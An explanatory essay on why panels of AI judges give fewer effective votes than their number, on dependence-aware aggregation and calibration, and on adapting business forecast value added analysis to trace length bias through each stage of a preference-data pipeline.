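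A Dawid–Skene model can sometimes do better than a majority vote. Suppose the same annotators choose the longer response 90% of the time when it is better. A 3–2 vote for the longer response then has probability 0.35 if the shorter one is better and only 0.07 if the longer one is. With enough pairs, the model can learn this difference from the pattern of votes and choose the shorter response despite a narrow majority for the longer one.

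But it can do so only if every pair in a class has the same error rates, and in real data those rates vary from pair to pair. In some pairs, the difference in length may be so striking that 90% of annotators wrongly choose the longer response. The model will confidently mislabel these pairs because they get the same votes as pairs in which the longer response is better.

### Nine judges, about two votes

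Many pipelines replace a group of annotators with a panel of AI judges, in the hope that models from different developers will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

The main test used ChaosNLI, a collection of three datasets in which 100 people labelled each item. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, balanced between items with high and low human agreement, and treated the majority human label as correct.

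For each pair of judges, Kohli then computed the correlation between their errors. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would raise this toward a limit of 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6, which is still fewer than three independent judges would provide.

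Kohli also simulated a panel of nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent votes. For each item, the simulation drew the nine votes 10,000 times using each judge's confusion matrix, which Kohli estimated separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli repeated the analysis on RewardBench, whose items are preference pairs.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Simulated independent majority | Actual majority | Best single judge | Dawid–Skene |
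|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 92.7% |

On MNLI, the real panel fell 22 points short of the simulated one and barely beat its best member. Item difficulty explained only about 7% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the dataset. The judges therefore shared a bias toward "contradiction" as well as a set of hard items.

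Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI. Kohli attributes this to the model misestimating error rates when judges are highly correlated. Weighting judges by their accuracy on human-labelled items raised the panel's score only to 72.2%. Choosing judges from different families did not help either. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

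Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguous sentences probably don't explain all of these shared errors. Some may still be reasonable readings, because the majority of 100 people is not always right.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. Each judge was right on 91–93% of them, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. All six frontier judges together were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. However, the enlarged panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the original three judges.

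*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Overly literal reading, shared training and a reluctance to give top grades could each have contributed to the correlation, but the data were not enough to tell them apart.

The effective number of votes measures how much noise a panel averages out, but not the panel's bias. If five annotators each err independently with probability 0.6, the panel has five effective votes, but its majority is still wrong 68% of the time. The effective number can even rise as the labels get worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already supported the losing response, so that the majority became wrong on nearly all of them. Reversing 20% of the labels lowered the measured correlation from 0.22 to 0.07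 and raised the effective number from 3.4 to 6.0.

### Aggregation methods that model the dependence

Several teams have tried to improve on a majority vote by modelling how judges' errors depend on one another. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of hidden factors. One factor is quality, and the others are confounders, such as length or style, that affect many judges at once. CARE splits the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores into one part that describes direct links between particular judges and another that describes hidden factors many judges share. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality. One version, CARE-Tensor, also divides the judges into three groups that are roughly independent given the hidden factors, and uses the joint pattern of scores across the groups to tell the factors apart.

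With 11 to 20 small language models as judges, CARE reduced the average scoring error on all six of its rating datasets, by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. One of its two versions was also the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets, but the better version varied by dataset. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time and the other version 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote. A developer would need some reference labels to know which version to trust.

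CARE can reduce a bias that affects some judges more than others, but not one that affects them all in the same proportion. Suppose every judge's score equals quality plus half of length, plus the judge's own noise. Quality and length then always appear in the same mixture, so the scores contain only one shared factor, and CARE will label it "quality". The proof that CARE's rating version can recover the factors excludes this case by assuming that the vectors of judges' weights on different factors are perpendicular. If judges weight length differently but length varies more than quality does, CARE may find both factors and label length as quality. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the strongest factor may not be quality, and one of their remedies is to use a small set of human-rated examples.

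Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists developed for interacting magnets. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label y, is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼ × Jⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ × Jⱼ × Jₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The term hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to vote "yes", and a positive Wⱼₖ means that judges j and k vote "yes" together more often than their separate tendencies would imply. Both can depend on y, so the pattern of agreement can itself be evidence about the true label.

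They prove that this can matter however many judges there are. Suppose that when the correct answer is "yes", almost all the judges agree, usually on "yes" but sometimes on "no". When the correct answer is "no", their votes are more mixed. A nearly unanimous "no" is then a sign that the answer is "yes". A majority vote gets those items wrong, and adding judges does not help, but a model that includes the pairwise terms can detect them.

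With six judges, the Ising model was right 90% of the time on a relevance task, 79% on toxicity and 68% on summaries, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted majority vote. It can correct a shared bias only when the judges' pattern of agreement is different when they are wrong than when they are right. If nearly all of them choose the longer response whether or not it is better, the model can't use their votes to correct the bias.

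Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, concentrates on differences in reliability. The model gives judge i a probability of

σ(αᵢ × θ − βᵢₖ)

of rating an item at level k or higher, where θ is the item's hidden quality, αᵢ the judge's reliability and βᵢₖ a threshold that reflects how lenient the judge is. It also uses ratings on related qualities, such as coherence and relevance, to inform one another. Ahn tested it on 100 random panels of five judges. With only 50 news summaries to learn from, AGORA's scores had an average correlation of 0.545 with expert ratings, compared with 0.518 for the simple mean. On the other two datasets the gains were about 0.01.

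AGORA assumes that judges are independent once an item's quality is fixed, and Ahn notes that it inherits any bias that all judges share. It can also penalise the one judge who lacks the bias. Suppose quality and length are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and four judges score quality plus half of length while a fifth scores quality alone. The four judges' shared target has a correlation of 0.89 with quality. If all five judges are equally noisy, the fifth agrees less with the others than they agree with each other, so AGORA gives it a lower reliability.

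### Why CARE improved on a majority vote when other methods barely did

Kohli argues, without testing the claim, that CARE must be subject to the same limit as the methods in the nine-judge study. This seems hard to reconcile with CARE's best result, on preferences between summaries, where it was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a majority vote. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the apparent conflict.

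CARE's judges gave graded scores, which contain more information than single votes. On the summaries, a simple average of these scores was right 68.3% of the time, which accounts for more than a third of CARE's gain over a majority vote. CARE also reduced error by 26.8% relative to a majority vote, but its advantage over a simple average on the same dataset was about 9%.

CARE's panel also had more judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each, and small models may well vary more in how strongly length or style affects them. CARE depends on that variation. Kohli's nine judges had fairly similar error rates, and removing any one of them hardly changed the effective number of votes. In Ahn's panels of five, CARE did about as well as the simple mean. Its correlation with human ratings was slightly higher on all three full datasets but no higher on any of the samples of 50 items.

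The two papers also measure success differently. Kohli reports how much of the gap to an ideal independent panel each method closes, and a method can beat a majority vote while leaving most of that gap open. A method that weighted judges by the correlations between their errors closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Hossain and colleagues got similar results with their own correlation-aware filters. When they used 100 human-labelled examples to choose an aggregation rule for each of eight factuality datasets, they ended up with a plain majority vote every time.

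Dependence-aware aggregation is therefore worth trying on a large and varied panel, if the developer checks it against reference labels. Reweighting the judges cannot remove a bias that they all have to the same degree, so neither CARE's gains nor Kohli's negative result is evidence about that kind of bias.

### Calibrating a panel against reference labels

Calibration can remove a common bias because it brings in information from outside the panel. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, first combines the judges' votes into a probability p, giving each judge a weight based on its accuracy on a labelled set. The method then corrects that probability:

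logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + γ × x + b,

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), x is a feature of the pair, and a, γ and b come from fitting the equation to the labelled set.

If p is the panel's probability that the longer response is better, a and b can correct a bias towards length. For example, the longer response might be better in 64% of the reference labels when the panel gives 80%, and in 10% when the panel gives 20%. Subtracting 0.8 from the log-odds of p corrects both figures, so a = 1 and b = −0.8. If p is instead the probability that the response on the left is better, the developer has to include the difference in length as the feature x, and γ measures the bias.

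On four benchmarks with up to 174 judges, Li compared calibrating the whole panel with keeping only its most accurate members. Calibrating the whole panel usually gave better probabilities, partly because even a judge that is wrong 70% of the time is informative once the method reverses its votes. Li did not measure the panel's bias towards any attribute.

However, the reported gains are hard to reconcile with the judges' accuracy. On JudgeBench, the calibrated panel had an average log loss of 0.016, which means it typically gave the correct response a probability of about 98%. Before calibration, the same panel chose the correct response only 74% of the time, and rescaling its confidence cannot identify which choices were wrong. The low log loss could arise if the correct response were in the same position in almost every pair, since the calibration could then learn to favour that position.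 This possibility also casts doubt on Li's finding that 30 to 75 labels are often enough.

A rough calculation suggests that measuring a bias takes more reference labels. If the panel and the reference labels disagree on a fraction d of n randomly chosen pairs, the standard error of the bias measure is about √(d / n). With disagreement on 20% of pairs, 75 reference labels give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 500 give 2 points. A six-point bias towards length would be hard to detect with 75 labels but fairly clear with 500.

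Calibration also moves the panel's scores towards the judgements of whoever made the reference labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were also reliable, so their ratings were not just noise. Calibrating this judge to the experts would therefore produce a very different correction from calibrating it to the crowdworkers. If the people who make the reference labels also favour longer responses, calibration will leave that bias in place.

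## Forecast value added in business forecasting

Calibration can correct a bias without showing which stage of the pipeline introduced it. Companies that forecast their sales have a similar problem. A statistical program typically produces the first forecast, and then planners, sales staff and executives change it in turn. If the final forecast is poor, its error does not show whose change was to blame. Forecast value added (FVA) measures each change separately by comparing the forecasts before and after it with actual sales. Developers can adapt this method to preference data.

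The idea of forecast value added predates the term. SAS's *Brilliant forecasting article from 1957!!! (Part 3)* (2015) summarises a 1957 article in which James Lorie of the University of Chicago compared two weather forecasters. A forecaster in St. Petersburg, Florida, can be right 95% of the time by predicting sunshine every day, while one in Chicago with the best available methods is right only 80% of the time, because Florida's weather is easier to predict. Lorie therefore wanted to judge a forecasting technique by how much it improved on a simple, cheap alternative.

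Michael Gilliland, who worked for the software company SAS, turned this principle into a routine for checking every step of a company's process. In *20 Years of FVA*, Gilliland (2023) describes the routine's purpose as finding waste, meaning activities that improve neither accuracy nor bias. Companies including Intel, Cisco and AstraZeneca have spoken publicly about using it, according to INFORMS's *Business forecasting effectiveness* (2011).

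### How to calculate it

In *FVA*, Gilliland (2013) defines forecast value added as the change in a measure of forecasting performance that can be attributed to one step or participant. To calculate it, a company needs one record for each item in each period, or 5,200 records for 100 items over 52 weeks. Each record contains a naive forecast, the program's statistical forecast, the final forecast after any manual changes, and the actual sales. The naive forecast is usually the previous period's sales, so the company can reconstruct it later, but it must save the statistical forecast before anyone overwrites it.

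The company then calculates the average error of each kind of forecast. Most use the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average of

100 × |forecast − actual| / actual.

The FVA of a step is the average error before it minus the average error after it, so a positive value means that the step improved the forecast. Gilliland gives this example:

| Forecast | Average error | FVA against naive | FVA against statistical |
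|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50% | | |
| Statistical | 40% | +10 points | |
| Final, after manual adjustment | 42% | +8 points | −2 points |

The program improved the forecast by ten points, and the manual adjustment then made it worse by two. A manager who compared only the first and last rows would see an eight-point improvement and might conclude that the whole process worked. The values for successive steps always add up to the total.

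The value a step adds also depends on the steps before it. A planner who cuts every forecast by a tenth will improve the output of a program that forecasts too high, but worsen the output of one that is already accurate.

A small difference may be due to chance, so analysts assume that a step has no effect and check whether the data contradict this. Suppose an adjustment changes the errors of individual forecasts by amounts with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 records, the average change has a standard error of 3 points, so an average change of −2 points could easily be due to chance. With 5,200 independent records, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. Real records are less informative because one heatwave or price cut can affect many products in the same week. Vandeput (2021), in *Data Science for Supply Chain Forecasting*, recommends measuring FVA over many forecasting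 cycles, and separately for business units whose customers behave differently.

### The naive baseline and the trouble with averages

An average error of 40% could be excellent for one product and terrible for another. The INFORMS article, which Gilliland also wrote, illustrates this with coin tosses. The best forecast for the share of heads is 50% for both 10 coins and 1,000. But the actual share has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points with 10 coins and 1.6 with 1,000, so even the most skilled forecaster can't predict the first as accurately as the second. Comparing a forecast with a naive one partly accounts for this difference in difficulty. Gilliland likens the naive forecast to the placebo in a drug trial.

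A company whose process fails this test should not necessarily adopt the naive forecast. If it sells 1,000 units one week and 100 the next, forecasts that copy the latest figure will make its production swing sharply. Gilliland suggests using a steadier method, such as a moving average, and including it in the report alongside the naive forecast.

The average FVA for a group of products can also hide large differences between them. At the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, analysts found that statistical forecasts were on average five points better than naive ones, and that manual changes then made them two points worse. When they plotted the results by product, the statistical forecast was considerably worse than the naive one for many products. The two-point loss from manual changes could hide similar differences. If manual changes improved forecasts for half the products by 10 points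 and worsened the other half by 14, the average would be −2, and abolishing all manual changes would also remove the helpful ones.

### Accuracy and bias in four companies' records

The mean absolute percentage error measures accuracy but does not show whether forecasts are too high or too low. To measure bias, the company has to keep the sign of each error when averaging, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a product sells 100 units in each of two months, and the program forecasts 80 and 120. The average absolute error is 20% and the bias is zero. If a planner changes both forecasts to 110, the average absolute error falls to 10%, but the forecasts now have an upward bias of 10%.

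Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied manual adjustments at four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and sat in on their meetings. At the three manufacturers, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

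Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) break down the same companies' data more fully in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*. The manufacturers adjusted 61 to 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer 8 to 14%. In the table, each arrow runs from the statistical forecast to the adjusted one.

| Adjustments | Number | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error | Median bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
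| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 9.8% too low → 9.4% too high |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 14.0% too high → 2.2% too low |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | none → 39.2% too high |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 22.3% too high → 3.6% too low |

The manufacturers' modest overall gain was the net result of a large gain from lowering forecasts and a large loss from raising them. Upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error but increased the mean, which suggests that a minority of very bad adjustments caused most of the loss. The planners were usually right that these forecasts were too low, but they raised them about twice as far as they should have, so the bias changed direction without getting appreciably smaller.

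Among the forecasts that the retailer's staff later raised, the statistical forecast was less biased than the naive forecast but no more accurate. The naive forecast was typically 12.1% too low, while the statistical forecast had no median bias. The median absolute error was 20.9% for the naive forecast and 21.2% for the statistical one. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the statistical forecast added nothing.

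Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor upward adjustments to optimism, especially about promotions. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, meaning sales were below the statistical forecast. Fildes and Goodwin also write that banning upward adjustments would have increased the improvement from 3.6 points to more than 20, but that figure matches the gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the gain would have been about 9 points.

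Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward adjustments went the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need good information before they risk a big change, but make many small ones just to show that they are doing their job. Yet when Fildes and colleagues used later data to test a rule that forbade small changes, the average error of the manufacturers' raised forecasts rose from 42.5% to 45.1%, because the rule left the large, harmful increases in place.

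The retailer's results have a different explanation, because its staff were often estimating the stock needed to prevent a shortage rather than likely sales. If the program forecast sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 to be safe. Comparing 550 with actual sales makes a sensible stock decision look like a bad forecast. People may mix up the two tasks even when they know the difference. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which targets for keeping products in stock influenced forecasts even though the instructions asked only for the most likely demand. In the paper's own experiment with 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, high targets led to more over-forecasting during promotions.

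### Correcting the adjustments

If planners are biased in a consistent way, a company can correct their adjustments instead of banning them. In their 2006 paper, Fildes and colleagues fitted an equation of roughly this form:

sales = a × statistical forecast + b × adjustment.

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the company should make only half of each change its planners propose. The researchers estimated the weights separately for each company, and for upward and downward adjustments, using about 80% of the data. They then tested the equation on later forecasts.

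| Adjustments in the test data | Number | Statistical forecast | Adjusted forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 639 | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 720 | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 627 | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 612 | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

The correction reduced the mean absolute error in all four groups. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, though, this error was no lower than that of the statistical forecast alone. Only the median error improved on the statistical forecast, at 18.9% compared with 21.0%. A cruder correction that halved every adjustment helped with the retailer's increases but raised the error on its decreases from 23.6% to 27.8%, because the planners were overconfident only in their increases.

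*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger study, a reanalysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when large. A debiasing procedure again improved the adjusted forecasts.

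The results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a 2023 version of the study, in which improvements ranged from 37.5 to 77.5% for bias and from 16.5 to 84.4% for FVA. These figures are probably the shares of products that improved. A company therefore cannot assume its own planners resemble the average.

In the 2025 study, Fildes and colleagues found little evidence that planners made good use of information the program lacked. Instead, the planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. In the 2023 version, these included the previous forecast's error and the previous adjustment, which tended to prompt another in the same direction. But none of the datasets recorded the reasons for the adjustments, so the researchers had to infer the planners' motives from the numbers.

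### Doherty's critique and the replies

*A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) is the most detailed criticism of the method. Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, a company that sells forecasting and supply chain software and promotes automated decisions as an alternative to manual adjustment. The method's advocates have commercial interests too, since SAS also sells forecasting software.

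The journal Foresight published the critique with five replies, all of which defend the method, judging by their titles. Baker (2024), in *FVA*, calls it the "gold standard" for collaborative forecasting, and Sologubova (2024), in *FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable*, takes a similar position. The titles of Vandeput's reply and de Kok's *Using FVA the Right Way* (2024) emphasise proper use. Igor Gusakov wrote the fifth reply. Baker, a supply chain consultant, had already acknowledged weaknesses in the method in *Enhancements to the Forecast Value Added Framework* (2023), and later debated it with Lokad's chief executive, Joannes Vermorel, at an event Lokad hosted.

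Doherty's main objection is that FVA measures correlation, not causation. Suppose a marketing manager raises the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, and sales rise. The increase may have had another cause, so Doherty concludes that the manager was lucky and that no amount of data could show otherwise.

This objection confuses the effect of an adjustment with the reason for it. If the company has saved both forecasts, and the forecast itself did not influence sales, the difference between their errors is the adjustment's effect on accuracy. That difference does not show whether the slogan sold the apples. Repeated measurement can also make luck an unlikely explanation. A planner who guessed the direction of 100 adjustments at random, with even odds each time, would get at least 60 right only about 3% of the time.

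Doherty is correct that a good record does not prove that a planner understands the market. If the program always forecasts too high, anyone who habitually lowers its forecasts will look skilful. At Fildes and Goodwin's retailer, some successful adjustments may simply have compensated for a poor program. On roughly 50,000 forecasts that nobody adjusted, the program's average error was 19.3%, compared with 17.5% for the naive forecast.

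Doherty also argues that companies should automate forecasting instead of measuring people's changes to it. The 50 best methods in the M5 competition, which used Walmart sales data, all relied on machine learning. Baker replied in the debate that 92% of the entrants had lost to a simple statistical benchmark. Neither figure settles whether companies should automate, because the competition did not test what a manager's knowledge of an unusual upcoming event would add. Vermorel accepted that sales staff have such knowledge but wanted them to give it to an expert, who would build it into the model and test it on past data. This would leave fewer manual changes to measure, but a company could still compare the model's errors with and without the new information.

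The critics' case is stronger on the value of accuracy. Vermorel pointed out that if a supplier has a minimum order size, a 60% accurate forecast and a 90% accurate one may lead to the same order. For a product that rarely sells, zero is often the most accurate forecast, but a shop that followed it would never stock the product. Baker cited a survey of eight consumer goods companies in which, per billion dollars of revenue, a 1% reduction in forecast error saved about $1.7 million in costs such as excess stock and another $1 million in costs such as lost sales. This suggests that accuracy gains save money on average, but it doesn't show that every gain does. Gilliland had conceded in 2011 that a company's goal is profit, not accurate forecasts.

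Doherty also objects that FVA treats the future as a single number when a range of outcomes would be more useful. But FVA's definition allows any performance measure, and Baker noted that de Kok had proposed a variant for probabilistic forecasts. Vermorel doubted that sales staff would ever edit probability distributions by hand.

Measuring people can also change how they behave. Doherty warns that departments may make needless adjustments to appear useful. But salespeople at the mattress company Tempur-Pedic made fewer frivolous changes when the company stopped requiring them to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to beat the computer. The effect may depend on whether a company rewards people for leaving a good forecast alone.

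Doherty's remaining complaint is that FVA can show that a step performs badly but not why. The company needs other records to explain the problem, starting with the reasons for each adjustment. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record these reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

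## Measuring each stage's contribution to bias in a preference pipeline

A developer can adapt forecast value added analysis to a preference pipeline by saving a copy of the data after each stage, measuring the bias in each copy, and attributing any change between consecutive copies to the stage between them. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of preference data, so the case for this adaptation rests on arithmetic and a few related studies.

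The closest of these is *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, by Hu, Li and colleagues (2024). They divided data collection into four steps: choosing prompts, generating responses, filtering the pairs with GPT-4, and having people review the remaining pairs. They then trained reward models on the data from before and after the human review. The review raised average accuracy on four public test sets from 67.5% to 68.3% for a 13-billion-parameter model, and from 70.4% to 71.4% for a 65-billion-parameter model.

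These gains are effectively FVA figures, but they measure accuracy, and a step can improve accuracy while biasing the data towards longer responses. The reviewers also discarded nearly half of the pairs, so the comparison cannot show whether the gain came from better labels or from a better choice of pairs.

### The procedure

1. Choose the attributes, and for each one write a rule that says which response in a pair has more of it. For length, the rule can be a character count. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, discussed below, gives an example for a finished dataset.
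2. Draw a random sample of the pairs that enter the pipeline, before any filter runs, and have careful annotators make reference labels for them. These annotators should not see the pipeline's labels or any AI suggestions.
3. Save a snapshot, a copy of the data as it stands, immediately after every stage. Give each prompt and pair a permanent identifier, and keep the pairs that a stage discards.
4. Compute the bias of each snapshot, which is its win share minus the reference share.
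5. Subtract each snapshot's bias from the next one's. The difference is the stage contribution.
6. Put an interval around each contribution by resampling prompts.

A positive stage contribution means only that the stage pushed the data towards the attribute. Unlike a positive FVA, it is not necessarily an improvement, though it helps if the data previously leaned away from the attribute.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) took 2,500 examples from the training data of four reward models and counted how often chosen features appeared in the responses people preferred. Repeating this count on every snapshot would provide most of what the procedure needs.

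How the developer draws the reference sample also affects the precision of the estimate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated estimating a language model's accuracy from 200 checked answers, drawn from groups that differed in the model's stated confidence. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Taking equal numbers from every group gave 4.6 points, because too many of the checked answers came from small groups. A developer whose prompts are mostly in English should likewise not take equal numbers from each language, unless the aim is to measure bias separately for each.

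Software for similar tracking already exists for conventional tabular data. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) describes mlinspect, which tracks the make-up of the data after each operation in a Python program, and mlwhatif, which reruns the program with an operation altered. mlinspect screens operations one at a time, so it can miss problems that span several, and neither tool can rerun human annotation.

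### A worked example

In this invented example, a pipeline starts with 10,000 pairs of responses. Each pair comes from a different prompt, and one response is longer than the other. Reference annotators label a random sample of 500 pairs and prefer the longer response in half of them. The pipeline's own annotators label all 10,000 pairs, then relabel them after the developer edits the rubric. An AI model then reviews the labels and changes some. Finally, a filter removes 2,000 pairs.

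| Snapshot | Longer response wins | Bias | Stage contribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 50% | | | |
| After first labels | 54% | 4 points | 4 points | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| After rubric edit | 57% | 7 points | 3 points | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| After model-assisted labelling | 63% | 13 points | 6 points | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| After filtering | 66% | 16 points | 3 points | 2.5 to 3.5 |

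The contributions add up to the total bias of 16 points. The AI model added 6 of those points and the annotators added 4, but someone who saw only the finished dataset might blame the annotators.

To find the intervals, the developer draws 10,000 prompts at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the whole table. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each contribution form its interval. The developer resamples prompts instead of pairs because pairs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Most labels do not change from one stage to the next, which makes the differences between stages much more precise than the levels at each stage. For the intervals to reflect this, the developer must keep each prompt's labels from every snapshot together.

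For example, suppose the AI model changed 8% of the labels from shorter to longer and 2% from longer to shorter. The standard error of the net change is

√((0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06²) / 10,000) ≈ 0.0031,

or 0.31 percentage points. Treating the two snapshots as unrelated samples would give 0.69 points.

The first interval is wide because only 500 pairs have reference labels. (It assumes that the first labels disagree with the reference labels on 20% of these pairs.) The later contributions do not depend on the reference labels, because the developer subtracts the same 50% from both snapshots and it cancels. Even without reference labels, the developer could establish that the AI model moved the data six points towards longer responses, but could not establish whether that shift was justified.

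These intervals cover only random variation in which prompts entered the pipeline. A different group of annotators might have reacted differently to the rubric edit. Annotators might also change their answers on a second pass because they are tired or remember the pair. To separate this effect from that of the rubric edit, the developer can have annotators relabel a random half of the pairs under the old rubric and the rest under the new one, then compare the two halves.

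Few developers would pay to label a whole dataset twice. A rubric edit usually applies only to new pairs, and the new prompts may differ from the old ones, so the developer needs anchor items, which are pairs that annotators label both before and after the change. With 500 anchor items, a rubric edit that moves 5% of labels towards the longer response and 2% away from it contributes 3 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.3. That is enough to detect the effect but not to estimate its size precisely.

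Contributions of equal size in percentage points can have different effects on a reward model, because Bradley–Terry scores follow log-odds. Raising an attribute's win rate from 54% to 57% adds 0.12 to the score difference, and raising it from 63% to 66% adds 0.13, but raising it from 90% to 93% adds 0.39, about three times as much. These figures are predictions, and the developer would have to retrain a reward model on the snapshots to check them.

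### Errors in the reference labels

Unlike a sales forecast, which can eventually be compared with actual sales, a preference pair has no later outcome to check against. Bias has to be measured against reference labels instead, so any error in those labels affects every bias measure.

Choi and colleagues give a formula for this error when people check whether answers are correct, and it carries over to preferences. Let θ be the true share of pairs in which the longer response is better. Let s be the probability that a reference annotator chooses the longer response when it is better, and α the probability that they choose it when it is worse. The reference share is then

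r = s × θ + α × (1 − θ).

Suppose the longer response is really better in only 40% of pairs, s is 0.95 and α is 0.20. The reference share is then 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.50. The reference set in the worked example could therefore be ten points too favourable to longer responses, in which case the finished dataset would have a bias of 26 points instead of 16. The first labels' contribution would rise from 4 to 14 points, and the later contributions would stay the same.

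Whether the later stages add bias or correct it depends on how often the longer response is really better. If it were better in 63% of pairs, the first labels would be biased against length by nine points. The rubric edit and the AI model together would have corrected that bias exactly, and only the filter would have added bias toward length.

Collecting more reference labels of the same quality does not help, because it only makes the estimate of r more precise. A developer who knows s and α can work backwards:

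θ = (r − α) / (s − α) = (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.40.

But estimating s and α requires another set of pairs whose answers are even more trustworthy, for example because several experts discussed each one. Choi and colleagues note that the data generally do not determine the true share when each pair has a single fallible label and the error rates are unknown.

Human reference labels may themselves be biased. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that people overlook misinformation and defer to signs of authority, and work in which human evaluators were sometimes more biased than the models. If the reference annotators like long answers as much as the pipeline's annotators do, the first labels will appear unbiased. Padded copies of responses offer a partial check for this.

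A developer can enlarge the reference set with an AI judge and use the human labels to estimate and correct the judge's errors, but this may save little human labelling. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides such a correction, with intervals that include the uncertainty from both the judged data and the human labels. Choi and colleagues tested 56 combinations of a judge and a judged model on multiple-choice questions, and in only six would the judge have reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision. On questions with images, none of the combinations did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its errors would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. This comparison did not count the work of finding the right mix of correct and incorrect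 answers, which would add to the judge's disadvantage.

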